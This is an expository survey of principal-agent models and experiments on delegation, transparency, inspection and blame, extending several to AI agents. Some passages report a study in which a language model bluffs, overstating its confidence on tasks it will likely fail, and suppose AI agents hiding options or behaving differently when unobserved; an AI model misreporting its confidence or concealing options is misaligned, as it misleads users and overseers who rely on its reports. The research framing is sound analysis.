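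Many principals can't write detailed contracts. Voters don't pay legislators by results, and most investors can only stay with a fund or leave it. In these cases, the agent's main incentive is the principal's opinion of him.

### When the agent wants to look able

An agent has *career concerns* if he wants the principal to think well of him so that she will keep him. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) showed that such an agent may make worse decisions when the principal can see what he chooses.

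Prat's numerical example fits a fund manager who puts a client's money into either shares or bonds each quarter. Shares and bonds are equally likely to do better. Half of all managers are able and half are poor, and neither the client nor the manager knows whether the manager is able. An able manager's analysis always favors shares when shares will do better, but is right only half the time when bonds will do better. A poor manager's analysis is right half the time in both cases.

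If the client sees what he bought and how it turned out, and assumes that he follows his analysis, she should think him able with these probabilities:

| | Shares did better | Bonds did better |
|---|---|---|
| He bought shares | 67% | 50% |
| He bought bonds | 0% | 50% |

Able managers never buy bonds when shares are about to do better, so that mistake ruins a manager's reputation. Buying shares when bonds do better doesn't hurt his reputation, because able and poor managers make that mistake equally often. When a manager's analysis points to bonds, it is right two times in three. If he follows it, the client will on average put the chance that he is able at 33%. If he buys shares anyway, the average will be 56%. So he buys shares whatever his analysis shows, which Prat calls *conformist* behaviour, and he is right only half the time. Clients who understand this learn nothing about him from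 his choice.

If the client sees only whether the quarter went well, the manager has no reason to favour shares. She should put the probability that he is able at 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure, so he follows his analysis to improve his chance of success. (Prat's draft mistakenly gives 2/5 after a failure, which doesn't affect the argument.) An able manager is then right 3/4 of the time and a poor one 1/2 of the time, for an average of 5/8. The client gets better decisions and also learns something about the manager's ability.

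The harm comes from the able manager's uneven skill. Let *s* be the probability that his analysis is right when bonds are going to win, which is 0.5 in the example. If *s* were 0.9, buying bonds would be a much better sign of ability. A manager whose analysis pointed to bonds could then expect the client's opinion of him to be 47% if he followed it and only 30% if he didn't. He is indifferent between the two at *s* = 0.75. When *s* is higher than that, the client can look at his choices without distorting them, and they help her judge him. She does better by committing not to look when *s* is lower. Prat's general condition likewise compares the reputation an agent gains by faking the more impressive analysis with the reputation he loses if events prove him wrong.

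The client will find that commitment hard to keep, because if the manager follows his analysis, his choices reveal the most about his ability in the same cases where she should have promised not to look at them.

Only the fear of failure deters agents from conforming, so a principal who reliably sees results can safely see more of the choices too. The risk of conformism is greatest when the choice is visible immediately but the result is years away. Prat gives the example of health reform, whose main provisions the public can read at once but whose effects take years to appear. He notes that Swedes can obtain the papers behind a public decision only after the government has implemented it. The release of the Federal Reserve's meeting transcripts has let economists study the effects of disclosure. Prat also cites a 1992 comparison that found American pension funds, whose overseers discuss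 strategy with the managers, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at returns. That fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

Prat makes the strong assumption that the manager doesn't care about his clients' returns at all. He also assumes that the manager doesn't know his own ability. A manager who knew it might make an unusual choice to show confidence, and Prat found that this reduces conformism without eliminating it. The model also leaves out other reasons for secrecy, such as hiding an agent's instructions from a rival.

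In Prat's model, the principal always gains from seeing results. Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, found that this depends on all mistakes being equally harmful. For example, an official might have evidence of a 30% chance of a flood. Evacuating the town does 1 unit of harm, and failing to evacuate before a flood does 10 (both figures are invented). He should evacuate, because staying has an expected harm of 3 units, compared with 1 for evacuating. But if the public will judge him by whether he was right, he will keep everyone at home, since that is right 70% of the time. Fox and Van Weelden also found that when one state of the world is likely enough in advance, the principal should see either the choice or the result, but never both.

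### Officials whom voters cannot remove

Voters who judge decisions poorly may do better to give up the power to punish officials for them. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) models a society that makes two decisions in turn, each with a right and a wrong answer. Voters favour the answer they think more likely to be right, and are correct with probability *p*. An official knows the right answer. He shares the public's aims with probability *π*, and otherwise wants the opposite. An elected official faces the voters between the two decisions, before they learn whether the first was right.

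An elected official who values his post more than getting his way will *pander*, choosing the popular answer whatever he knows. With *π* = 0.8, the expected number of right decisions out of two is:

| Who decides | Voters know little (*p* = 0.6) | Voters know a lot (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum (2*p*) | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Official they can't remove (2*π*) | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Elected official who panders (*p* + *π*) | 1.40 | 1.70 |
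| Elected official who doesn't pander | 1.63 | 1.73 |

An official who panders to voters is never the best choice, because he copies them on one decision and does as he likes on the other. An elected official who cares more about the decision than about keeping his post does slightly better than one whom voters can't remove, because an unpopular choice is weak evidence that his aims differ from the voters', and they can respond by removing him.

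Pandering becomes useful if voters are likely to learn in time whether the first decision was right. If an official values staying in office twice as much as getting his way, and the chance that voters find out is above one half, he makes the right choice even if he has the wrong aims. The total then rises to 1.80. Independent auditors can help voters find out, but in this model auditing is useful only when voters can remove the audited official.

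An official with a secure post also has more reason to study a question than a politician who would lose his seat by acting on what he learned. Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials whom voters can't remove are most useful when voters know little, good information is hard to acquire and results are slow to appear. They would also give such officials the decisions in which a majority is likely to seriously harm a minority. But they would allow these officials less discretion than elected ones, and would leave the most important decisions to politicians, because on those decisions a politician's wish for a legacy is more likely to outweigh his wish for re-election.

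Technical questions therefore strengthen the case for delegating and weaken the case for holding the delegate to account through elections. But an official nobody can remove chooses correctly only with probability *π*, and the model draws him at random from a pool. If *π* were 0.55, voters with a *p* of 0.6 would do better to decide for themselves.

### Paying to check

A principal who has to pay for information must decide how often to check on her agent, whose behaviour depends on how often he expects her to check. Suppose a check costs her *c* and always catches and undoes misbehaviour, which would otherwise cost her *L* = 20. The agent gains 1 by misbehaving unnoticed and loses 4 if she catches him. If she always checked, he would behave, and her checks would be a waste of money. If she stopped, he would misbehave, and she would want to start again. This is called an *inspection game*,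 and in its only equilibrium both parties act unpredictably.

The agent is willing to vary his behaviour only if misbehaving gains him nothing on average. If she checks with probability *k*, this requires

(1 − *k*) × 1 = *k* × 4, which gives *k* = 20%.

She is willing to vary hers only if a check saves exactly what it costs. If he misbehaves with probability *m*, this requires

*mL* = *c*, which gives *m* = *c*/*L*.

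When a check costs the principal 2, the agent misbehaves 10% of the time. When it costs her 8, he misbehaves 40% of the time. She checks 20% of the time in both cases, because that rate depends only on his gains and losses. For the same reason, raising his penalty from 4 to 9 halves how often she checks but doesn't change how often he misbehaves.

This reasoning assumes that they choose simultaneously, that each knows what the other stands to gain and lose, that a check never misses anything, and that *c* is smaller than *L*. It also assumes that she can't commit to a rate of checking. If she could announce a rate of 21% and keep to it, he would always behave. With checks costing 8, her expected cost would fall from 8 to about 1.7. Holmström similarly noted that, in his own model, a tiny chance of an exact check is sufficient if the penalty is heavy enough.

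Complexity and secrecy both make checking harder, which raises *c*. In the inspection game the agent gains nothing from this until *c* exceeds *L*, when the principal stops checking and he misbehaves every time. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that organisations which use algorithms to make decisions resist transparency because they want to avoid scrutiny. They may spend too little on quality where it is hard to observe, and may concentrate on preventing errors that people would notice and blame on them while neglecting the rest. A principal who judged such an organisation by its visible errors would overrate it.

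Checking works differently when the agent's job is to find a good option. The minimum-quality rule for bridge designs assumed that the mayor could recognise a good design at no cost. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Its agent may lie about an option's value, and the principal has to pay to learn the true value.

Suppose there are 100 designs, each with a 1% chance of working. A working design is worth 100 to the mayor, and inspecting one costs 2. On her own she wouldn't inspect any, because each inspection would give her only a 1% chance of gaining 100. She would pick a design without inspecting it, which is worth 1 on average. But if the engineer knows which designs work and must submit one for inspection, he gains nothing by submitting one that doesn't work. The chance that at least one design works is 63%, so she can expect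 about 61 after paying for the inspection. If an inspection cost more than 100, she would again pick a design without inspecting it.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved that neither relying on the agent's proposal nor searching without him guarantees the principal any fixed fraction of the best achievable result. If consulting him is free, choosing the better of the two approaches for each case guarantees her at least a third of that result, or half if all inspections cost the same.

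The person who decides whether to check an agent's work doesn't always bear the loss from its errors. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) considers people who must either verify an AI system's output or trust it. As an illustration, suppose that 100 colleagues each write an entry for a shared handbook with an AI system's help. Checking an entry takes 3 units of effort from its writer and prevents errors that would do the group 10 units of harm, or 0.1 per person. Each writer is better off not checking, but if nobody checks, each saves 3 and loses 10 to the accumulated errors. Hila models this kind of situation as a prisoner's dilemma and argues that it can lock a society into lower standards of evidence. He proposes norms and institutions that commit people to checking. His argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how far people have already stopped checking.

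### What the agent reports and leaves out

A principal could ask the agent how confident it is instead of checking every task. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who hears an AI agent's confidence and then either pays it to do a task or does the task herself. The agent is paid even if it fails, and the user sees how well it does only if she delegates. Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by bluffing. They also found that the agent sometimes understates its confidence under some conditions, all of which require the user to think that honest agents are a minority.

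The researchers then put a large language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. If the two kinds of task were equally common, only 64% of its high-confidence reports would be about tasks it would probably complete, though its low-confidence reports would still reliably indicate probable failure. On real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points when the researchers asked it directly and by 19 in the game. The gap between its confidence in right answers and in wrong ones was half as large in the game as under direct questioning.

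The researchers calculate that this bluffing destroys 68% of what a trusting user would gain by delegating to an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how the agent bluffed could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. The calculations represented the user as a formula, and the game gave the agent a motive to bluff. The experiment therefore shows how one model behaves when it has such a motive, but provides little evidence about how many deployed agents have one. Arghal and colleagues argue that training on human feedback can create this motive without anyone intending it.

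An agent can also leave out some of the options, as in Auster and Pavoni's model. In the earlier example, the mayor capped bridge spending at $800,000. Suppose now that each sum pays for a different repair method, and that she relies on the engineer to tell her which methods exist. With these numbers, his best plan is to describe the methods that cost up to $634,000 and one that costs $966,000, and not mention the methods in between.

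The mayor will then permit the $966,000 method, because without it a bridge in terrible condition would get only $634,000 of repairs. She would have ruled it out if she had known of an $800,000 method. Her expected loss rises from 0.029 to 0.036, while the engineer's falls from 0.021 to 0.007.

If she already knows about the $800,000 method, he gains nothing by hiding the others. In this model, someone giving a second opinion could therefore protect her by mentioning a single moderate option. She should also list what she permits rather than what she forbids. If she only lists what she forbids, he can use any method she has never heard of, so he has no reason to tell her about new ones.

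Auster and Pavoni also surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Those who knew less about finance reported being offered fewer products, which they perceived as more extreme. The model predicts this, although advisers might have had other reasons for offering them fewer products.

### Agents without careers

Some of these results hold even if the agent has no career to protect. Auster and Pavoni's result requires only that the agent be biased and know the options better than the principal does. An AI agent that draws up shortlists could leave the same gap if its training or its operator's instructions favoured expensive options. Hajiaghayi and colleagues' rules require only that the agent's proposals respond to what the principal will accept.

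If an agent doesn't respond to penalties, its rate of misbehaviour *m* is fixed, and the principal should check whenever the expected loss *mL* exceeds the cost of a check *c*. If the agent misbehaves 30% of the time and each lapse costs 20, she should check every task when a check costs 2 and none when it costs 8. More expensive checks therefore reduce checking and leave misbehaviour unchanged, whereas in the inspection game they increase misbehaviour and leave the rate of checking unchanged.

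Some developers aim to train agents that behave well whether or not anyone checks. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) includes a set of principles under which a model should behave consistently even when it thinks nobody is observing it, and be as transparent about itself as it can. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes agents whose overriding aim is to keep their principals informed and able to correct them. For example, such an agent might consider telling its principal what it is thinking in case its reasoning is flawed. If such training worked, a user could trust an agent's stated confidence. But somebody would still have to check whether it had worked, preferably in ways the agent didn't recognise as a test.

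An AI agent with no interest in its reputation would have no reason to conform, so its principal could watch its choices without harm, unless training had the same effect as ambition. Human raters might score a financial agent on how able it seems before its investment results are known. With the numbers in Prat's example, they should think it 60% likely to be able if it buys shares and 33% if it buys bonds. Training that rewards high scores would then teach the agent to buy shares whatever its evidence shows, even if it has no desires. Prat's clients eventually learn to disregard a choice that every manager makes, but raters who follow fixed guidelines might keep rewarding it. This extends Prat's example and is not a finding about real training, but it suggests scoring agents on results where those arrive quickly and mistakes are about equally harmful.

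Competition could select for similar behaviour. If customers prefer agents that sound confident, agents that bluff will spread even if no developer set out to build one. Companies that sell agents also have reputations and incomes to protect, so career concerns that are absent from the software may still affect how they train it.

An AI agent that is indifferent to approval resembles Maskin and Tirole's official whom voters can't remove, while an agent that its developer keeps retraining to please its users is more like their politician who panders. On questions that users judge poorly, the indifferent agent should serve them better, provided its developer has given it aims close enough to the users' own.

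## Formal models of how an agent represents preferences

An agent whose aims are close to its principal's can still act differently than she would, but not all of those differences affect the outcome. Suppose three housemates each propose a budget for repairs and spend the middle figure. Two of them propose $500 and $700. The third, Ana, would have proposed $950, but her agent proposes $800. The house spends $700 either way. If the housemates spent the average instead, the agent's error would cut the budget from $717 to $667.

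### Matching choices or matching outcomes

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) say that agents represent a group well if every member can expect the same payoff from the final decision as when the members take part themselves. They judge the agents by the worst case across a chosen set of decision procedures. With those proposals, Ana's agent is a perfect representative if the set contains only the middle-figure rule, but a poorer one if the set also contains averaging.

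A more obvious test is whether the agent says and does exactly what the person would in every situation. Jarrett and colleagues consider this test both "too strong" and "too weak". It is too strong because it penalises differences of wording or style that don't affect the result. It is too weak because small errors can compound over a long exchange. Suppose an agent gives the reply its principal would have given 95% of the time, and any wrong reply derails a negotiation. If the errors are independent, the chance that the negotiation is still on course after 20 replies is only 36%. (An exact copy would reproduce the outcome too, so this objection applies only to imperfect copies.)

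Because the definition judges agents by outcomes, Ana's agent could insult a housemate in her name and still count as a perfect representative if payoffs depend only on the budget. An agent that got her a better budget than she could have got herself would count as imperfect, because the definition measures fidelity rather than how much the principal gains.

### Copies that lean towards the average

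An agent has to fill the gaps in what it knows about a person. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, assume that it fills them with what people in general prefer. Suppose Ana's ideal is 10 on some scale and the general preference is 0. If she has told her agent enough for it to give her own preference half the weight, it will ask for 5. Telling it more would take up more of her time.

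In the model, two people send agents, and the group adopts the average of what the agents ask for. Suppose each agent gives its principal's preference half the weight. If Ana wants 10 and Ben wants −10, their agents ask for 5 and −5, and the group settles on 0, as Ana and Ben would have done in person. If both want 10, the group settles on 5 instead of the 10 they would have agreed on in person. Judged by outcomes, the same agents represent Ana and Ben perfectly when they want opposite things but badly when they want the same thing.

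People who disagree also have more reason to inform their agents than people who agree. Suppose Ana's loss is the squared distance between the decision and her ideal, and Ben has already given his agent half the relevant information. Giving her own agent half cuts Ana's loss from 156 to 100 if Ben is her opponent, and from 56 to 25 if he is her ally. Because she gains less when he is an ally, she is more inclined to rely on him than to inform her own agent. Chen and colleagues proved that, across the group, using agents never brings decisions closer to what the members want than taking part in person would. Individual members can still do better with agents, and the time saved may be worth more than the loss.

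An agent that leans towards average preferences serves people with unusual preferences worst. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) presents a model in which such people are less likely to delegate to a generative AI system.

### Searching through noisy copies

An agent can consider far more options than a person can. Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, asks whether this advantage makes up for the agent's errors in representing people. Her main example is a dating platform, but she also applies her model to hiring and buying a house.

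Each person has *k* personality traits, which make them a point in *k*-dimensional space. A woman looking for a partner is at the centre, and the candidates are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 around her. She wants the candidate closest to her. The platform makes an AI copy of everyone by adding a random error with standard deviation *σ* to every trait. It picks the candidate whose copy is closest to her own copy. Alternatively, she can meet a few random candidates in person, judge without error how close each one is to her, and choose the closest.

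With one trait, the best of *m* people she meets is at an average distance of 1/(*m* + 1). If the platform's pool is unlimited, it will find someone whose copy matches hers exactly. But the two people will still differ, because the errors in their copies hide the difference between them. With *σ* = 0.05, they differ by 0.056 on average. Meeting 17 people gives a slightly smaller average distance of 1/18, or about 0.0556. Liang proved that for any number of traits and any size of error, some finite number of meetings beats an unlimited pool, because adding candidates does not correct the copies.

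With enough traits, the number of meetings needed falls to two. One reason is that close matches become rare. The chance that a random candidate is within distance *r* is *r*ᵏ, so 90% of candidates are within 0.9 with one trait, but only about one in 38,000 with 100. The other reason is that errors add up. The typical total error in comparing two copies is about 0.07 with one trait and 0.7 with 100, so the best-matching copies increasingly match by luck.

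These are the average distances for *σ* = 0.05. The figures for a pool of 10,000 come from Liang's simulations and the rest from her formulas:

| Traits | One random person | Better of two people met | Best match among 10,000 copies | Exact match in an unlimited pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.866 | 0.366 | 0.218 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.497 |
| 150 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.864 |
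| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9985 | 0.9990 | 0.9988 |

As the number of traits grows, every method approaches the result of picking one person at random. The proof compares how fast they get there. Meeting a second person reduces the expected distance by

*k* / [(2*k* + 1)(*k* + 1)],

which is roughly 1/(2*k*). The platform's advantage over a random pick shrinks faster than 1/*k*, even with an unlimited pool, so two meetings eventually win. In the simulations they overtake a pool of 10,000 at about 150 traits. By the same formulas, they overtake an unlimited pool only at around 600.

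Two meetings do only slightly better than the platform when there are many traits. With 1,000 traits, they are hardly better than a random pick, and with 10 or 50 traits the platform does much better than they do. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against relying on a huge pool than for relying on two meetings.

The result also depends on how the model adds traits. Because the radius of the ball stays at 1, people differ less on each trait as the number of traits grows. A candidate typically differs from the woman by 0.29 on each of ten traits but by only 0.03 on each of 1,000, while the copies' error stays at 0.05. If the error shrank in proportion to the differences, an exact match would stay within about 0.25 of her on average for any number of traits, and an unlimited pool would always beat two meetings. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how accurate real copies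 are, and experiments have begun to measure this.

Liang notes that the theorem matters only if compatibility depends on many traits that don't predict one another, and cites studies suggesting that a few core attributes aren't enough. She also shows that making the copies better, unlike adding candidates, can improve the match without limit.

A platform that knows some candidates better than others may rarely choose the ones it knows less well. Suppose it knows half the candidates well, and its copies of the other half have twice the error. It also knows the woman well, and both halves are equally compatible with her. With a very large pool and *σ* = 0.05 for the better copies, it will pick from the two halves almost equally often if there are 50 traits or fewer. With 100 traits, it will pick from the well-known half 93% of the time, because the larger errors scatter the poorer copies so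 widely that few land near the woman's copy. She benefits from this, since a match between good copies is more reliable.

### Misleading one's own agent

In Chen and colleagues' model, people can withhold information from their agents but can't lie to them. Otherwise, if Ana knew that her agent halved the amount she said she wanted, she could claim to want 20, and it would ask for the 10 she really wants.

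*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives a general rule for when such a lie benefits the principal. An action is *reachable* if some report, true or false, would lead the agent to take it, so choosing what to tell the agent means choosing among the reachable actions. The most a principal can gain by lying is the difference between what she would get from the reachable action that is best for her and what she gets by being honest. She cannot gain by lying exactly when honesty leads the agent to a best reachable action.

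Suppose a painting is worth $80 to a collector, and the only rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Her agent bids whatever she says the painting is worth. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, the collector gains nothing if she is honest, because she pays $80 for something worth $80. If she says $40, she wins 40% of the time and gains $40 when she does, for an average of $16. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the rival's bid, she gains $32 on average if she is honest, and she can't gain more by lying.

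If the agent instead bids half of what she reports, she should be honest in the first-price auction and claim a value of $160 in the second-price one. So her reason to lie comes from a mismatch between the agent and the auction. But an agent can be bad even if it gives her no reason to lie, for example if it bids $10 whatever she tells it.

A safety limit can also make lying worthwhile. If the developer capped bids in the first-price auction at 40% of the reported value, a collector who reported honestly would have an agent that could bid no more than $32. By claiming that the painting was worth $100, she could get it to bid the ideal $40. Dube tested 25 language models in simulated auctions with a less strict cap, and with every model, an honest report led to a worse result than the best one reachable. But Dube applied the cap after the models had chosen their bids, so the experiment confirms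 the calculation with real models but doesn't show that their own safety training rewards lying.

To lie successfully, a principal must know how the agent will respond and what options it has. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) shows that she can lose by misstating her preferences if she doesn't know the options. Suppose an AI travel agent's designer has built in a $30 penalty against budget airlines, which the traveller doesn't mind using. She can adjust only the weight the agent gives to price. Offered a $100 budget flight and a $120 regular one, the agent picks the regular flight. If she overstates her concern for price by doubling its weight, the agent picks the budget flight and saves her $20.

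But there might also be an $85 flight with a long layover that she would pay $50 to avoid. If the agent gives price double weight, it picks that flight, which leaves her $15 worse off than if she had been honest. The more complex the set of options, the harder it is for her to know whether a lie will help.

### When a faithful copy is the wrong delegate

Even an agent that shares its principal's preferences exactly may not be the best one to send, because other people respond to the agent they face. A driver with a dented car can't credibly threaten an expensive lawsuit over it, but an insurance company can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* credits the economist Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960 with the idea of making a commitment by using an agent with irreversible instructions.

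Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the margin on each unit is 12 minus their total output. If the rival produces 4, a firm that produces *q* earns (8 − *q*)*q*, which is highest when *q* is also 4. In the ordinary equilibrium, both firms therefore produce 4 and each earn 16. Now suppose one firm's manager is visibly committed to producing 6. The rival's best response is to produce 3, so the margin is 3. The rival earns 9, and the committed firm earns 18, compared with the 16 it would have earned if its manager had been free to pursue profit as the owner would.

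Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, showed that owners who care only about profit may pay their managers partly for sales, which makes a manager act as if each unit earned more than it does. If both owners do this, each firm produces 4.8 and earns 11.52, less than in the ordinary equilibrium. But if only one owner went back to rewarding profit alone, that owner would earn 10.24, so neither wants to stop alone. Both would gain from agreeing to use faithful managers, at their customers' expense.

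The best distortion depends on how the firms compete. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms sell somewhat different products and set prices instead of quantities, owners want managers who are less eager to sell than the owners are. Each firm's higher price encourages the other to raise its own, and both earn more than they would with faithful managers.

All this requires the rival to see the manager's instructions. If the rival can't see them and keeps producing 4, the firm that produces 6 has a margin of 2 and earns only 12. Announcing the instructions isn't enough, because if the rival believed the announcement and produced 3, the owner would do best to secretly tell the manager to produce 4.5, which would earn 20.25. The rival can work this out, so it has no reason to believe the announcement.

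Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that hidden contracts can't serve as commitments if everyone knows that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating the agent. He added that these conditions typically fail, so terms that an owner includes only to motivate a manager or share risk may also commit the manager.

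A commitment also loses credibility if the owner and manager can freely rewrite the contract after the rival has moved. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, found that it can remain credible in some games if the owner can't see what the rival did. The owner then can't tell whether a manager who asks for new terms has a good reason, and may refuse. The owner's ignorance, usually a weakness for a principal, therefore makes the manager's instructions more credible.

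*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes handing a game over to an autonomous program as a form of commitment, because the participants can't change course while it is under way. An AI agent's system prompt is a weaker commitment, since outsiders generally can't see it and the operator can rewrite it. Publishing the prompt would help only if the operator could also prove that the agent was using it and would keep using it. Publishing it might also reveal too much, since a seller who reads that a shopping agent may spend up to $60 on a kettle has a reason to ask for $60.

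### Preferences that form while deciding

These models assume that people know what they want before the process starts, but some patients in the breast surgery trial were unsure which operation they wanted. An agent for one of those patients would have had no settled preference to copy, and her own choice might have depended on who explained the options to her.

Jarrett and colleagues' definition allows a person's behaviour to depend on everything that has happened so far, so she may argue differently after hearing a good point. But it uses fixed preferences to value the outcomes, so it can't describe someone whose preferences change. Jarrett and colleagues applied it to groups who write opinions on a political question and then criticise a draft consensus statement. The participants never see one another's opinions, which limits how far they can change one another's minds.

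In a footnote, Immorlica and colleagues allow that a user may recognise a good option only "when they see it". Liang's in-person search comes closest to this, because the woman doesn't have to describe what she wants. But the model assumes that she judges each person perfectly at one meeting, which favours meeting in person, and that nobody she meets changes what she is looking for.

Someone who visits ten houses may realise at the sixth that she cares more about light than space. If she had sent an agent with the preferences she started with, it might have chosen a large, dark house. That choice would have matched her instructions, and without seeing the other nine houses she might never have learned that she wanted something else.

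## Laboratory experiments on control and blame

The formal models assume that a principal delegates whenever she expects a better result from it. They leave out how much she likes being in charge and who gets the blame if things go badly. Experimenters can test whether these matter by setting payoffs so that the models yield a definite prediction, then comparing it with what people do.

### Keeping control at a cost

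Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority into a card game. A principal and an agent pick one of 36 cards. One card lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Of the face-down cards, one is best for the principal, another is best for the agent, and the other 33 pay nothing, so neither player should pick blindly. The principal starts with the right to decide and can give it to the agent before anyone searches. Each player then chooses an effort between 0 and 100, which is the percentage chance of learning what every card pays. Effort costs points. After the search, the player without the right to decide recommends a card, and the other player picks one.

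In the version that most favours delegation, the principal gets 40 points from her best card and 35 from the agent's. The agent gets 40 from his best card but only 20 from hers, so he has much more reason to search if he will make the choice. In the experiment, agents' effort averaged 65 when they had the right to decide and 17 when they didn't. A principal who cares only about points should always delegate here, but principals did so only 42.7% of the time. They averaged 26.6 points when they delegated and 18.4 when they kept control. In another version where theory also predicts delegation every time, principals delegated 35.5% of the time.

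Fehr and colleagues asked principals how much effort they expected from their agents. In 92% of the cases where a principal kept control in the first version of the experiment, her own expectations implied that she would have earned more by delegating and then choosing her own effort well. Underestimating agents therefore doesn't fully explain why principals kept control. Practice increased delegation only a little. In a 50-round game with a larger reward for delegating, principals delegated 56.5% of the time over the last 25 rounds.

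Principals seem to dislike being overruled. A principal who has delegated may still search, find her best card, and then see the agent pick his own best card. She gets 35 points, the same as if she had found nothing. But principals were less likely to delegate again after this happened, and in a survey they rated it 4.59 out of 7, compared with 5.97 for the same payoff when they didn't know their best card. In a variant where the principal couldn't search after delegating, and so had nothing for the agent to overrule, the delegation rate was 67.1%. It was 41.3% in a comparable game where the agent could overrule her, even though delegating paid better in that game.

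Fehr and colleagues suggest that the motive is regret. A principal who finds her card too late knows that she would have got it if she had kept control. She can avoid finding out by not searching. In the version most favourable to delegation, 37% of principals who delegated put in no effort, although the first 5 percentage points of effort would have cost them only about 0.06 points. If people behave like this outside the laboratory, some principals who delegate will also stop gathering the information they would need to check their agents.

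*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured how much people value control for its own sake, as distinct from regret over a particular card. Each principal decided what she would do if she kept control, and also set the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand control over. At that threshold, keeping control and handing it over should be worth the same to her. Each option amounts to a gamble with known chances and payoffs. Later in the session, the researchers offered her the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with no agent and no decision attached, and asked what guaranteed sum she would accept in place of each.

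A principal who valued control only for the money it brought would put the same price on the lottery that matched keeping control and the one that matched delegating. On average, participants priced the delegation lottery about 17% higher, as if they would give up a $10 result of their own only for an $11.70 result from an agent. Risk aversion can't easily explain the gap, because the same person priced both lotteries.

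Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tested three possible reasons why people in France and Japan might value control for its own sake: a desire for independence from others, for power or for self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, and the desire for self-reliance was the only significant motive in either.

### Paying someone else to toss the coin

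People also delegate decisions that they are capable of making themselves. Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026), in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, had 589 people in the UK choose between lotteries online. For a fee, a participant could instead copy the choice that one of five earlier participants had made. This resembles copy trading, in which a platform such as eToro repeats another investor's trades in a customer's account. Copying is an unusual kind of delegation because the agent decides on his own behalf. The earlier participants didn't know that anyone might copy them.

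In the simplest task, participants chose between two lotteries that paid the same amounts, one with heads and tails swapped, so neither choice could be better. Even so, 54% of them delegated when the fee was 10 pence and they couldn't see what earlier participants had earned. At a fee of £1, about 15% of average earnings, 44% did. Delegation was about 11 percentage points more common when the task was to divide a budget among six lotteries, where expertise might help. But the £1 fee was more than even the worst decision-maker stood to lose through poor choices in that task.

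Freer and colleagues attribute the delegation of trivial choices to "blame shifting", a term they use for any wish to avoid making a decision. The choices affected nobody else, so any blame could only have come from the participants themselves. Laziness explains little of the delegation. In a follow-up with 200 people, participants had to complete each task before deciding whether to replace their answer with someone else's, so delegating saved them no work, yet the delegation rate fell by only about 7 percentage points.

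The participants were also swayed by luck. Freer and colleagues chose the five earlier participants so that the two who had earned the most were poor decision-makers. When participants could see only earnings, more than 90% of those who delegated picked one of those two. More than 90% picked one of the good decision-makers when they could see only a rating of decision quality. When they could see both, they split about evenly. Adding earnings to the rating made their choice of agent worse, because earnings depended mostly on chance and the rating already contained the useful information.

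Oddly, people hold on to decisions in one experiment but pay to give them up in another. Freer and colleagues point to differences in incentives, timing and information, and suggest that some people may delegate too much and others too little. The possibility of being overruled may also matter. An agent in the card game has his own interests and can ignore what the principal has found out, whereas an earlier participant whose choice is already recorded can't overrule anyone. When Fehr and colleagues removed overruling from the card game, principals became much more willing to delegate.

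### Selfish results through an agent

Other experiments add someone who can lose from the decision. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. A principal doesn't have to ask for a selfish split, because she can stop hiring agents who share too much, which gives an agent who wants the work a reason to share less. In Bartling and Fischbacher's summary of the explanation, the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is just carrying out orders.

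Agents don't always make the result more selfish. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let principals choose whether to delegate the split. Those who kept the decision gave less than agents did. Hiring an agent can let people get a selfish result with a clearer conscience, but the least generous principals may have felt no need for that and preferred to decide themselves.

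### Who gets punished

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether delegation also protects the principal from punishment by other people. Their game has four players: a principal, a possible delegate and two recipients. A fair split gives each player 5 points, and an unfair one gives the principal and the delegate 9 each and the recipients 1 each. The principal can choose either split or hand the choice to the delegate, who can't refuse. One recipient, drawn at random, can then spend 1 point to take up to 7 points from the other players.

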